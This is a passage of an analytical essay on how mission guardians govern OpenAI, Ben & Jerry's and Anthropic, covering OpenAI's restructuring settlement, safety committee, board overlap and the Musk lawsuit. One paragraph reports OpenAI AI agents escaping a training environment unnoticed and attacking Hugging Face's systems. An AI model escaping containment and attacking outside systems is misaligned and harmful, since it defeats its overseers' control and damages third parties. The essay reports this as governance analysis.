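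Sutskever and Murati are poor examples of safety-oriented researchers leaving because the dismissal failed. Fried and Reiter come close to making that connection when they write that the reportedly most safety-oriented researchers, including these two, eventually left to start competing ventures. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, though he may also have had other reasons, since he had voted to dismiss the chief executive and then lost his board seat. Murati's stated complaints were about management, not safety.

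OpenAI's shift towards products had also started well before November 2023. Campbell said she watched the company become less of a research organisation during her years there. In notes from September 2022, before ChatGPT launched, Murati described $100 million in revenue as the company's most cited goal and recorded Altman's position that it didn't matter how they reached it. This looks like the drift described in the previous section, and it was under way while the original board was still in place. The directors did not cause it, but before they tried to remove Altman, they had done little that outsiders could see to slow it.

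The dismissal may still have made things worse for the safety staff. OpenAI lost two directors because of it who had been willing to confront management, and Campbell testified that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Employees who worried about safety had also seen the most powerful people who shared their worries lose in public, which probably discouraged them from speaking up. That is a plausible reason to leave six or twelve months later, but none of these people has given it on the record.

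OpenAI still does safety work. It publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework, and in February 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" the company took a better approach to safety than xAI, Musk's AI firm. But she did not withdraw her main point that OpenAI would find it hard to achieve its mission without the kind of work her team had done.

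## OpenAI since 2024: restructuring, state attorneys general and the Musk lawsuit

In 2024 the nonprofit still controlled OpenAI and early investors' returns were still capped, both of which made it harder to raise money. Investors who could buy ordinary shares in other AI companies had little reason to accept a cap, or a board that owed them nothing and had recently dismissed the chief executive without warning. SoftBank, a Japanese investment firm, was ready to invest $30 billion, but only $20 billion if the caps stayed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the new arrangement lets the company raise capital and attract and keep the staff it needs.

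### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners behind the Not For Private Gain open letter, says the nonprofit would have become a minority stockholder and lost its right to choose the directors and its power over the release of models. Press reports in January 2025 put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

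The plan would also have freed OpenAI's business from public supervision. State attorneys general oversee charities, and they had authority over the business only because a charity ran it. If the new company had ignored its mission, only its stockholders could have sued.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, when news of a conversion first came out. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, and under state law she represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the deal. She worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters and holds charitable assets.

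On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and the *Not for Private Gain* letter followed later that month. OpenAI replied to the petition on 15 May in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), telling Bonta that it contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. OpenAI had already given up the most disputed part of the plan on 5 May, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC.

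Jennings's office credits the reversal to pressure from her and Bonta, which probably explains most of it. But OpenAI's leaders also had their own reason to keep a friendly nonprofit in charge, because a controlling nonprofit can protect the sitting directors from investors just as well as it can protect the mission. As the campaigners point out, the Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid from Musk.

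In return, the same announcement ended the caps on investors' profits. The nonprofit thereby lost its claim to profits above the caps, which could have been worth more than everything else it owned if AI proves as lucrative as OpenAI's founders expected.

### The October 2025 settlement

OpenAI signed an agreement with Bonta on 27 October 2025. The next day Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" and OpenAI completed the conversion. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

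Neither attorney general endorsed the deal. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta promised only not to object, provided that OpenAI had given him accurate information. In exchange, OpenAI accepted conditions. The campaigners count 20 across the two states' largely matching documents.

Several terms of the restructuring help the attorneys general monitor the company. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, while Delaware law requires a report only every two years, and only to stockholders. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta twice a year, and senior executives every quarter. The Foundation must also give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's stated mission, a cut in its own powers, or a move of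 either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

This entitles Bonta to notice, but he cannot block a change by himself. He would have to persuade a court, which for disputes about the memorandum is the Superior Court in San Francisco. Three weeks' notice does give him enough time to prepare a lawsuit. Jennings also secured advance notice of significant changes in governance.

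OpenAI and the California attorney general can also end the memorandum whenever both agree in writing, so a later attorney general could release the company from the settlement. California has its own economic interest in OpenAI. The memorandum's opening paragraphs emphasize the jobs and tax revenue that the company brings to the state, and its first condition is that both headquarters stay there. An official who wants to keep a large employer may hesitate to take it to court.

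### Who chooses the directors, and who owns the company

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. As long as it holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give the shares up. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its stated mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or a material part of its assets, issue more Class N stock, or create other shares with a vote in the election of directors (with an exception for some Class B shares).

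But other stockholders can also dismiss directors. The campaigners found that OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation allows a two-thirds vote of stockholders to remove a director, though the other stockholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter therefore slightly overstate the protection of OpenAI's guardians when they describe them as fully insulated from investors. Investors could remove some directors they considered too cautious, but the Foundation would appoint the successors, so this right falls well short of a termination power.

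They would also struggle to get enough votes. In October 2025 the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to The American Bazaar. If the Foundation voted all its shares against a removal, the others would need about 67 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or nine votes in ten. The Foundation's share can shrink as the company sells new stock, and at 20% the others would need five votes in six.

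*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. The nonprofit's old stake was reportedly around 2%, plus its claim on everything above the caps, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gained or lost from the exchange. The campaigners think the public lost unless the warrant is very generous.

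The stake also changes the Foundation's incentives. Mission guardians are supposed to gain nothing when the company makes more money, but the Foundation now gains a great deal. If its safety committee stopped a product and the company's value fell by 5%, the Foundation would lose $6.5 billion at the 2025 valuation. Its directors would not lose this money personally. But they have announced $25 billion of spending on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, and a conscientious director could easily think about the patients whom a delay would harm. The campaigners similarly complain that the warrant, which pays out only if the company grows very fast, may bias the committee towards speed.

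Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, the largest outside stockholder, gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the arrival of artificial general intelligence is verified, whichever comes first. Its earlier licence excluded artificial general intelligence, so the nonprofit could keep such a system off the market. According to the campaigners, that exclusion has gone. The nonprofit was once meant to govern this technology itself, but now has only its ordinary powers over directors and safety.

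### Only the mission counts, on safety

Ordinary PBC directors balance profit against the public benefit. But on "safety and security issues", OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders.

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur attack a power grid, and that fixing the problem would take three months and cost $3 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $3 billion against the danger and release the model anyway. OpenAI's directors have to leave the $3 billion out of their decision. This restriction is the best thing the attorneys general obtained, because it removes the argument that directors owe it to investors to hurry.

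A director who considers only the mission could still find reasons to hurry. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and she could believe that humanity benefits when OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, which takes money. She could then give weight to the $3 billion for the mission's sake, and it would be hard to prove in court that she was insincere.

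The rule also covers only safety and security. The memorandum does not define these terms, except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides. The campaigners regret that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, for example. A company can do much harm to its safety aims by lobbying against laws that would enforce them.

Critics have also accused OpenAI of quietly dropping safety from its mission statement, in *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard they published a year after the settlement. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he considers this less important because the attorneys general still require a focus on safety and the Foundation still has its veto. He is probably right about the law, since the rule on safety decisions binds the directors whether or not the mission statement mentions safety.

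OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter and use its principles to carry out the mission. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project if it comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Jennings's office regarded the Charter as a key concession. But the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so in the campaigners' view it does not legally bind the company.

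### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot serve as a director of OpenAI Group. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right".

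On paper, the committee's power to hold back a model is a much better tool than the old board had. In November 2023 the directors could express their distrust only by dismissing the chief executive, which put the whole company at risk. Staff would find a two-month delay to one model far easier to accept. They might complain, but they would be unlikely to leave en masse.

Kolter also has better access to information than the directors had when ChatGPT came out. He may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives everything the directors receive. This helps only if executives are frank with the directors, which the old board doubted. The Foundation can also ask for access to OpenAI's research, models and employees, free of charge. If OpenAI Group disputes what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

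There seems to be no public record of the committee ever halting or delaying a release. This proves little about whether the committee works, because engineers who expect an objection may fix a problem before the committee sees it, and a delay it demanded in private would look like any other delay. But it also means that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee exercises real oversight or simply approves what it is given. The precise extent of its powers is also hidden, because the main description is in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

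The committee had a reason to act in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *Report Card*, nobody at OpenAI noticed the escape, and the company had recently dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks. Bonta's office is investigating. Blocking a release could not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI had not released the agents. But the committee also has wider authority over development, and it might have prevented the attack by demanding better containment in time.

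OpenAI released its next major model, Astra, in early September. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for the news site InternetUA, said the committee has the final say over such releases and noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. The committee presumably let Astra go ahead a few weeks after the attack became public, but the public has no way to know whether it had good reasons or insisted on new safeguards first.

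Paul Christiano, one of the committee's newer members, has been more outspoken. He helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, left OpenAI in 2021, and joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable, and that developers should slow down where necessary. He also wrote that he found his fellow directors serious about the problem. He asked the world to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results", though the committee has so far given outsiders very little to judge.

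The campaigners also doubt that a few part-time directors can oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own. The *Report Card* claims that the settlement requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but California's memorandum contains no such requirement. The Foundation has the right to demand people and resources, and its directors decide whether to use it.

### Nine people on both boards

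Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, all except Kolter and Christiano, are also directors of OpenAI Group. The settlement required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and Christiano's appointment met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline. Two months before his appointment, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

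The Foundation's main power is to remove the company's directors if they neglect the mission. With this overlap, nine people would have to judge their own performance, and they could outvote the other two. Altman, the chief executive, is one of the nine, so he helps choose the people who supervise him. The campaigners warn that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire will be "effectively meaningless".

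Nine directors sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so each has two sets of duties that can conflict even when the director acts in good faith. On safety the duties coincide, because both boards must follow the mission, and this makes the overlap less damaging than it first appears. On most other business, the nine may give weight to investors as directors of OpenAI Group but not as directors of the Foundation. When the Foundation and the company negotiate over staff, technology or money, the same nine people represent both sides. The settlement addresses this with annual training in how to keep the two roles apart, which the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers will provide.

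Critics also doubt that the directors are as independent as OpenAI says. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* points out that the company's board decides who qualifies, and that OpenAI's list of independent directors has included Taylor and D'Angelo. Evidence from Musk's lawsuit has since made both look less independent. According to the *Report Card*, D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman personally owned shares in Cerebras, a chip maker, when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it about two months after the settlement. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that is one of OpenAI's business partners. Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These ties don't prove that any contract was bad for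 OpenAI, but directors who have them are poorly placed to oversee the business independently.

Some critics reject the whole arrangement. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He does not mention November 2023, when the nonprofit's board tried to do roughly that by firing Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, so the episode does little to weaken Weissman's argument.

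Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite failure. They think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk of another meltdown, since the Foundation's directors can still override investors and nothing requires them to use that power sensibly. Fried conceded to Gioino that the present directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy", but argued that an arrangement has to work for decades, under successors nobody can foresee. The overlap in directors makes today's board less likely to confront management, but it also means that the directors know the business well, unlike the isolated board of 2023. Two outsiders on a board of eleven can ask awkward questions, and they may be able to do more on the safety committee. A majority of Foundation-only directors would be a stronger check, and nothing in the settlement prevents the Foundation from appointing one.

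### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed the first papers for an initial public offering (IPO), though it had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year. He said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" "given everything happening with safety", and denied feeling any pressure to do so. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether executives find it easier to talk about a frightening future than about present troubles.

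EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Brockman had said in November that it would be ready to list that year (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

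A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation would still choose the directors through its Class N shares, and people who bought ordinary shares on the exchange could not elect the board. The share sale would reduce the Foundation's 26% stake unless it bought more, making it somewhat easier for the other stockholders to remove a director. Listing would also lower the minimum holding that stockholders need to sue over the balance between profit and mission.

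The greater danger to the Foundation's control comes before the listing, when OpenAI learns what investors will pay for shares that carry so little power. Fried told Gioino that if the structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The Foundation's board would have to consent to any loss of its own powers, and nine of its eleven members would also be directors of the company seeking the money. Bonta or his successor would have 21 days to respond. OpenAI has already changed its structure once because investors disliked it, so such a request is realistic, though none has been reported.

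After a stock market listing, thousands of employees would be able to see each day how a decision by the safety committee had affected their savings, and the committee's members would know this.

### Musk v. OpenAI

While the attorneys general were negotiating, Musk was trying to enforce OpenAI's mission in court. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, and claimed that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a money-making business without his knowledge. He first sued in March 2024 and moved the case to a federal court in California a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

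Two claims against OpenAI and its co-founders reached the jury: breach of charitable trust (using money given for a charitable purpose for something else) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He sought $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject the case, finding unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI had argued that he missed both deadlines, three years for the first claim and two for the second. The jury's role was only advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explained, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and dismissed the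 claims. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported.

The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so their verdict does not vindicate the restructuring. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not rule on the accusation against Microsoft, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business.

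Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that the only question was when they did it. The jury had already answered that question. The judge herself pointed out a further obstacle to his appeal. When Musk should have known enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact.

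### A donor and an attorney general

Musk spent more than two years on his lawsuit and obtained no change in how OpenAI is run. The attorneys general took just over a year, without a trial, to secure the mission-only rule, the committee's veto and the right to be told of major changes. Much of the difference was due to timing. Jennings began her review before OpenAI had converted, when the company needed to know that she would not challenge the deal, so she could set conditions. Musk was asking a court to undo decisions OpenAI had made years earlier.

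The attorneys general and Musk also had different standing to speak for the public. An attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries and does not have to show a personal injury. Musk had to present himself as an injured donor, which exposed him to questions about what he knew and when. He also owned a competitor, so even people who agreed with him about OpenAI had reason to doubt his motives. Few donors without a competing business interest could have paid for such a case.

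The result is evidence against Tallarita's view that attorneys general are too busy to police nonprofits, although OpenAI was perhaps the most prominent charity in the country and a smaller one might not have got as much attention. The two officials also kept pressing OpenAI during their review. In a letter to its board about recent deaths and young people's use of chatbots, which MLex published, they wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce it.

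But Musk's lawsuit, unlike the settlement, made OpenAI's executives and former directors testify publicly under oath and forced the company to hand over documents about its leaders' private investments. The attorneys general negotiated in private, and their agreement did not make public important papers such as the resolution on the safety committee's powers. Congressional investigators and ten other state attorneys general have since taken an interest in Altman's business dealings, according to the *Report Card*. Much of what is publicly known about those dealings came out through Musk's case.

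The verdict does not prevent Bonta or Jennings from acting, because it concerned Musk's delay and their power to supervise the Foundation does not depend on his claims. They could go to court if the Foundation's directors kept someone on the company's board who was undermining the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. To win, they would need to know what the committee had seen and the reasons for its decision. The campaigners have asked them to insist that the committee write down its reasons at the time of each important release.

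## Ben & Jerry's: guardians who damaged their own cause

OpenAI's critics mostly fear that its overseers will be too timid, but Fried and Reiter also fear that they will be too bold. Their main evidence is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for profit and for progressive causes such as livable wages and sustainable farming. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. In April 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever agreed to pay $326 million for the company, according to Unilever's *Schedule TO* (2000), a filing on the offer. The founders said in the same announcement that they would have preferred to stay independent.

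To close the deal, Unilever agreed to share power over its new subsidiary with people it could not dismiss. Fried and Reiter believe no company with investors had done this before.

### What the board could and could not do

The new board of Ben & Jerry's had eleven seats. Unilever owned every share but filled only two seats, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine, and only they could elect their successors or remove one another.

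The board had authority over the brand and corporate giving, and "primary responsibility" for the company's historical social mission. The founding documents divided that mission into 11 priorities, such as sustainability, support for nonprofits and opposition to a growth hormone used on dairy cows. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in a way that most directors reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity".

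Unilever kept everything else, including the budget and daily operations. It appointed the chief executive after consulting one or two directors, and the chief executive ran the staff, the factories and the website. The directors could object to a decision, but they had no employees of their own to carry out a different one.

The merger agreement, which Cohen attached to his *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022), also let directors sue personally over the appointment or removal of a board member, but not to enforce the board's powers over the mission and the brand. Only the company, which Unilever owned, could sue to enforce those powers. When the board sued in 2022, it acted in the company's name and over the opposition of Unilever's two directors.

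For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. The board supported flavours to celebrate Barack Obama's presidency in 2009 and to promote action on climate change in 2015. By its own account, it also saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, by objecting when the chief executive proposed closing it in 2008. Relations were often tense, and the directors sometimes considered suing.

### The licence in Israel

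Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders, and from about 2014 campaigners pressed the board to end those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who ran the nonprofit Oakland Institute, became board chair in 2018. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to distribution in Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling there, and Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law bars a company from discriminating between customers by location.

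On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in what it called the "Occupied Palestinian Territory" and would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement also said that the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement, a promise the chief executive had inserted against the board's wishes. The directors could not change the company's website, so they sent NBC their own statement, accusing Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement.

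Fried and Reiter argue that the decision fell outside the board's mission. The merger agreement allowed the mission to evolve only in ways consistent with its history, the company's articles called it "nonpartisan", and in 2000 Ben & Jerry's had agreed to help Unilever sell ice cream in Israel. These are fair points, but the articles also spoke of eliminating injustice in "international communities", and the company had sold a flavour celebrating a Democratic president, which was hardly nonpartisan. The two sides' supporters disagree about whether the sales were an injustice or ending them unfairly singled out Israel. Unilever and the board settled their first lawsuit before a court ruled on what the mission covered.

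### What it cost Unilever

Many American politicians took the announcement as support for the movement to boycott, divest from and sanction Israel. More than 30 states already had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott the country, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. Zinger sued in the United States, as did some of Unilever's shareholders, and Israeli plaintiffs brought two class actions. The activist investor Nelson Peltz bought Unilever shares and advised its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement two months later.

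Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value very quickly. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure measures the boycott's effect alone. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, as rising commodity prices cut into its margins. Reuters linked Jope's departure to a failed bid for part of the drug maker GSK as well as to Peltz's arrival. By Gioino's count, the states sold almost $1 billion of holdings, less than 1% of a company then worth about $150 billion. Still, if the dispute caused even a tenth of the $10 billion fall, it cost Unilever's investors three times what the company had paid for Ben & Jerry's.

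### How Unilever got around the board

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring to him everything he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. A year earlier his licence had been about to expire, but the settlement let him sell the ice cream for as long as he liked.

The board sued only after the transfer closed. It settled that December, and Unilever agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. But Unilever rejected the groups Mittal picked, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and public statements and had threatened to dismantle the board. Unilever denied this. In 2025 it dismissed the subsidiary's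 chief executive, David Stever. Ben & Jerry's said he was dismissed for supporting its activism. Greenfield quit the company during the dispute.

Unilever had meanwhile decided to spin off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which listed in Amsterdam in December 2025. Magnum immediately changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A retroactive nine-year term limit disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Only the owner's two appointees remained. Magnum said it would appoint an independent chair, who would then choose new independent directors, even though the independent directors were supposed to choose all their own members.

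The former directors called this "corporate overreach" and asked to add it to their lawsuit. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the case but let claims about payments and governance continue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). Three new independent directors, whose backgrounds include civil rights and free speech, joined the board that month (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*).

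Both sides are still arguing in public. Cohen said in June that Magnum was in the "process of destroying" the brand's future by stopping it from criticising President Donald Trump. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's remained a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, lost its funding in June 2025 after Unilever accused its trustees of resisting an audit. A year later it warned that its operations were at risk, though Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). In September Magnum said Mittal had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

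### Fried and Reiter's argument

Fried and Reiter accept the usual worry that guardians will give in to pressure, but point out that the independence that lets guardians resist pressure also protects them when they make bad decisions. An ordinary director who starts a ruinous fight may lose her seat and much of the value of her stock. Ben & Jerry's directors risked neither, at least until Magnum changed the bylaws.

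Fried and Reiter do not count a loss to investors as a failure if it advances the mission, because guardians are there to give up profit for the mission. They see a clear failure only when guardians hurt investors and also set back the mission as the guardians themselves understand it. They call this "double trouble", and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk". The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted the ice cream out of the territories, but their campaign ended with a permanent seller there.

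Their other example of double trouble is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. They doubt that directors answerable to people with money at stake would have caused either crisis.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors. They also leave out the chocolate maker Hershey, because the trust that controls it exists to fund a school and so has as much interest in profit as any other shareholder.

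They predict that few companies will copy the arrangement, and advise regulators not to rely on it. If one company gives up a dangerous but lucrative project, a rival without guardians will probably take it up. Where guardians exist, they favour a termination power like the one Anthropic's stockholders hold, though they concede that this makes guardians more likely to do too little. They do not claim that guardians always fail, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's are good for society. Fried discloses that he has given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts they describe.

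### Testing the argument

The only two companies whose investors could not dismiss the guardians have both had a crisis, though their record looks better when measured in years. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its crisis and OpenAI nearly five, or roughly one crisis every 13 years. Two events are too few for a reliable estimate, but even this rate would trouble anyone designing a company to last for decades. Fried and Reiter stress that nobody in 2000 could have guessed what the directors' successors would be fighting about in 2021.

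The quiet years are also hard to interpret. If the board did save the Waterbury factory, its private objections worked, and the public would not have heard about many such successes. But a board that rarely upset its owner may have been doing too little, and the public record doesn't show which is true.

OpenAI is the weaker of the two examples. Its directors have said they removed Altman over his lack of candour, and the departures that followed had several causes. Investors also did well, since employees were selling shares at an $80 billion valuation three months later. Fried and Reiter reply that the outcome was bad whatever the directors' motives. But those motives matter if the standard is the directors' own view of the mission.

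Fried and Reiter are right that Ben & Jerry's directors defeated their own cause, because the board had said it wanted the sales to stop, and they did not. The directors did win money for Palestinian farmers, and Zinger did not get the English-language trademarks. The directors may also have cared more about taking a position than about where the ice cream was sold, a possibility that Fried and Reiter mention in a footnote. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the fight was about whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".

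Their explanation is less convincing. They blame guardians with too much freedom, but the directors' plan failed because Unilever had more power. The board believed it had a veto over the trademark, but Unilever completed the transfer and the directors could only sue afterwards. If the directors had been able to block the deal, Zinger's licence would have expired and the sales would probably have ended, costing Unilever even more. The case is therefore at least as strong an argument for giving guardians powers they can use without going to court as for making them easier to dismiss.

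Ben & Jerry's is also a poor guide to how cautious an AI company should be. Its directors took a position on a conflict that their product had not caused, while an AI company's guardians are supposed to prevent harm from the product itself. Suppose that halting a model costs investors $3 billion, and that releasing a dangerous one would do $300 billion of damage to everyone else. Guardians could then halt 99 safe models for every dangerous one, and society would still break even. Fried and Reiter accept that AI could threaten humanity and that guardians inside the companies might help.

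That calculation assumes the halt prevents the damage. If the owner finds a way around it, as Unilever did, or a rival releases a similar model a month later, investors lose the $3 billion and the public is no safer. AI guardians also have a much vaguer mission than Ben & Jerry's 11 priorities. If Ben & Jerry's board could read a position on the West Bank into a mission about farming and fair wages, a future AI board might read a great deal into "the benefit of all humanity."

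## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: its powers and its record

Of the three companies that Fried and Reiter examine, Anthropic is the only one whose investors can dismiss the guardians of its safety aims. Anthropic wanted both trustees powerful enough to restrain it and billions of dollars from investors. Most disputes about the trust are over which of these goals the company compromised.

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which Anthropic wrote into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021, soon after the company was founded. Anthropic did not plan for the committee to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, it looked for flaws in the design with help from Morley, Berger, Simmerman and two advisers from Harvard. In 2023 the committee became a purpose trust under Delaware law, with five voting trustees.

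The trustees' power comes from Class T common stock, a special kind of share that only the trust holds. The stock lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, but it pays no dividends and would pay nothing if the company were liquidated.

### From one seat to a majority

The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It would gain the right to elect a second and then a third on fixed dates, or sooner if Anthropic raised enough money. The third seat was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, so the trust gained the right to elect a second director in July 2024 and a third, and so a majority, that November, two and a half years early.

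Anthropic said the slow start gave it a chance to correct an untested design, and argued that young companies work best with few people to consult. Tying the seats to fundraising also made sense because investors gain influence as they put in more money.

The board later grew to seven seats, with four belonging to the trust. Anthropic may add seats without the trust's consent only if the trust fills at least half of the new ones. This protects the trust's majority, because if Anthropic adds two seats at a time and the trust fills one of each pair, the trust goes from three of five seats to four of seven and then five of nine.

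No trustee sat on Anthropic's board when Fried and Reiter checked in February 2026. The trustees can therefore judge the directors from outside, whereas nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors would have to judge themselves. But Anthropic's trustees are also further from the company's daily business, and unlike OpenAI's safety committee, they cannot veto the release of a model.

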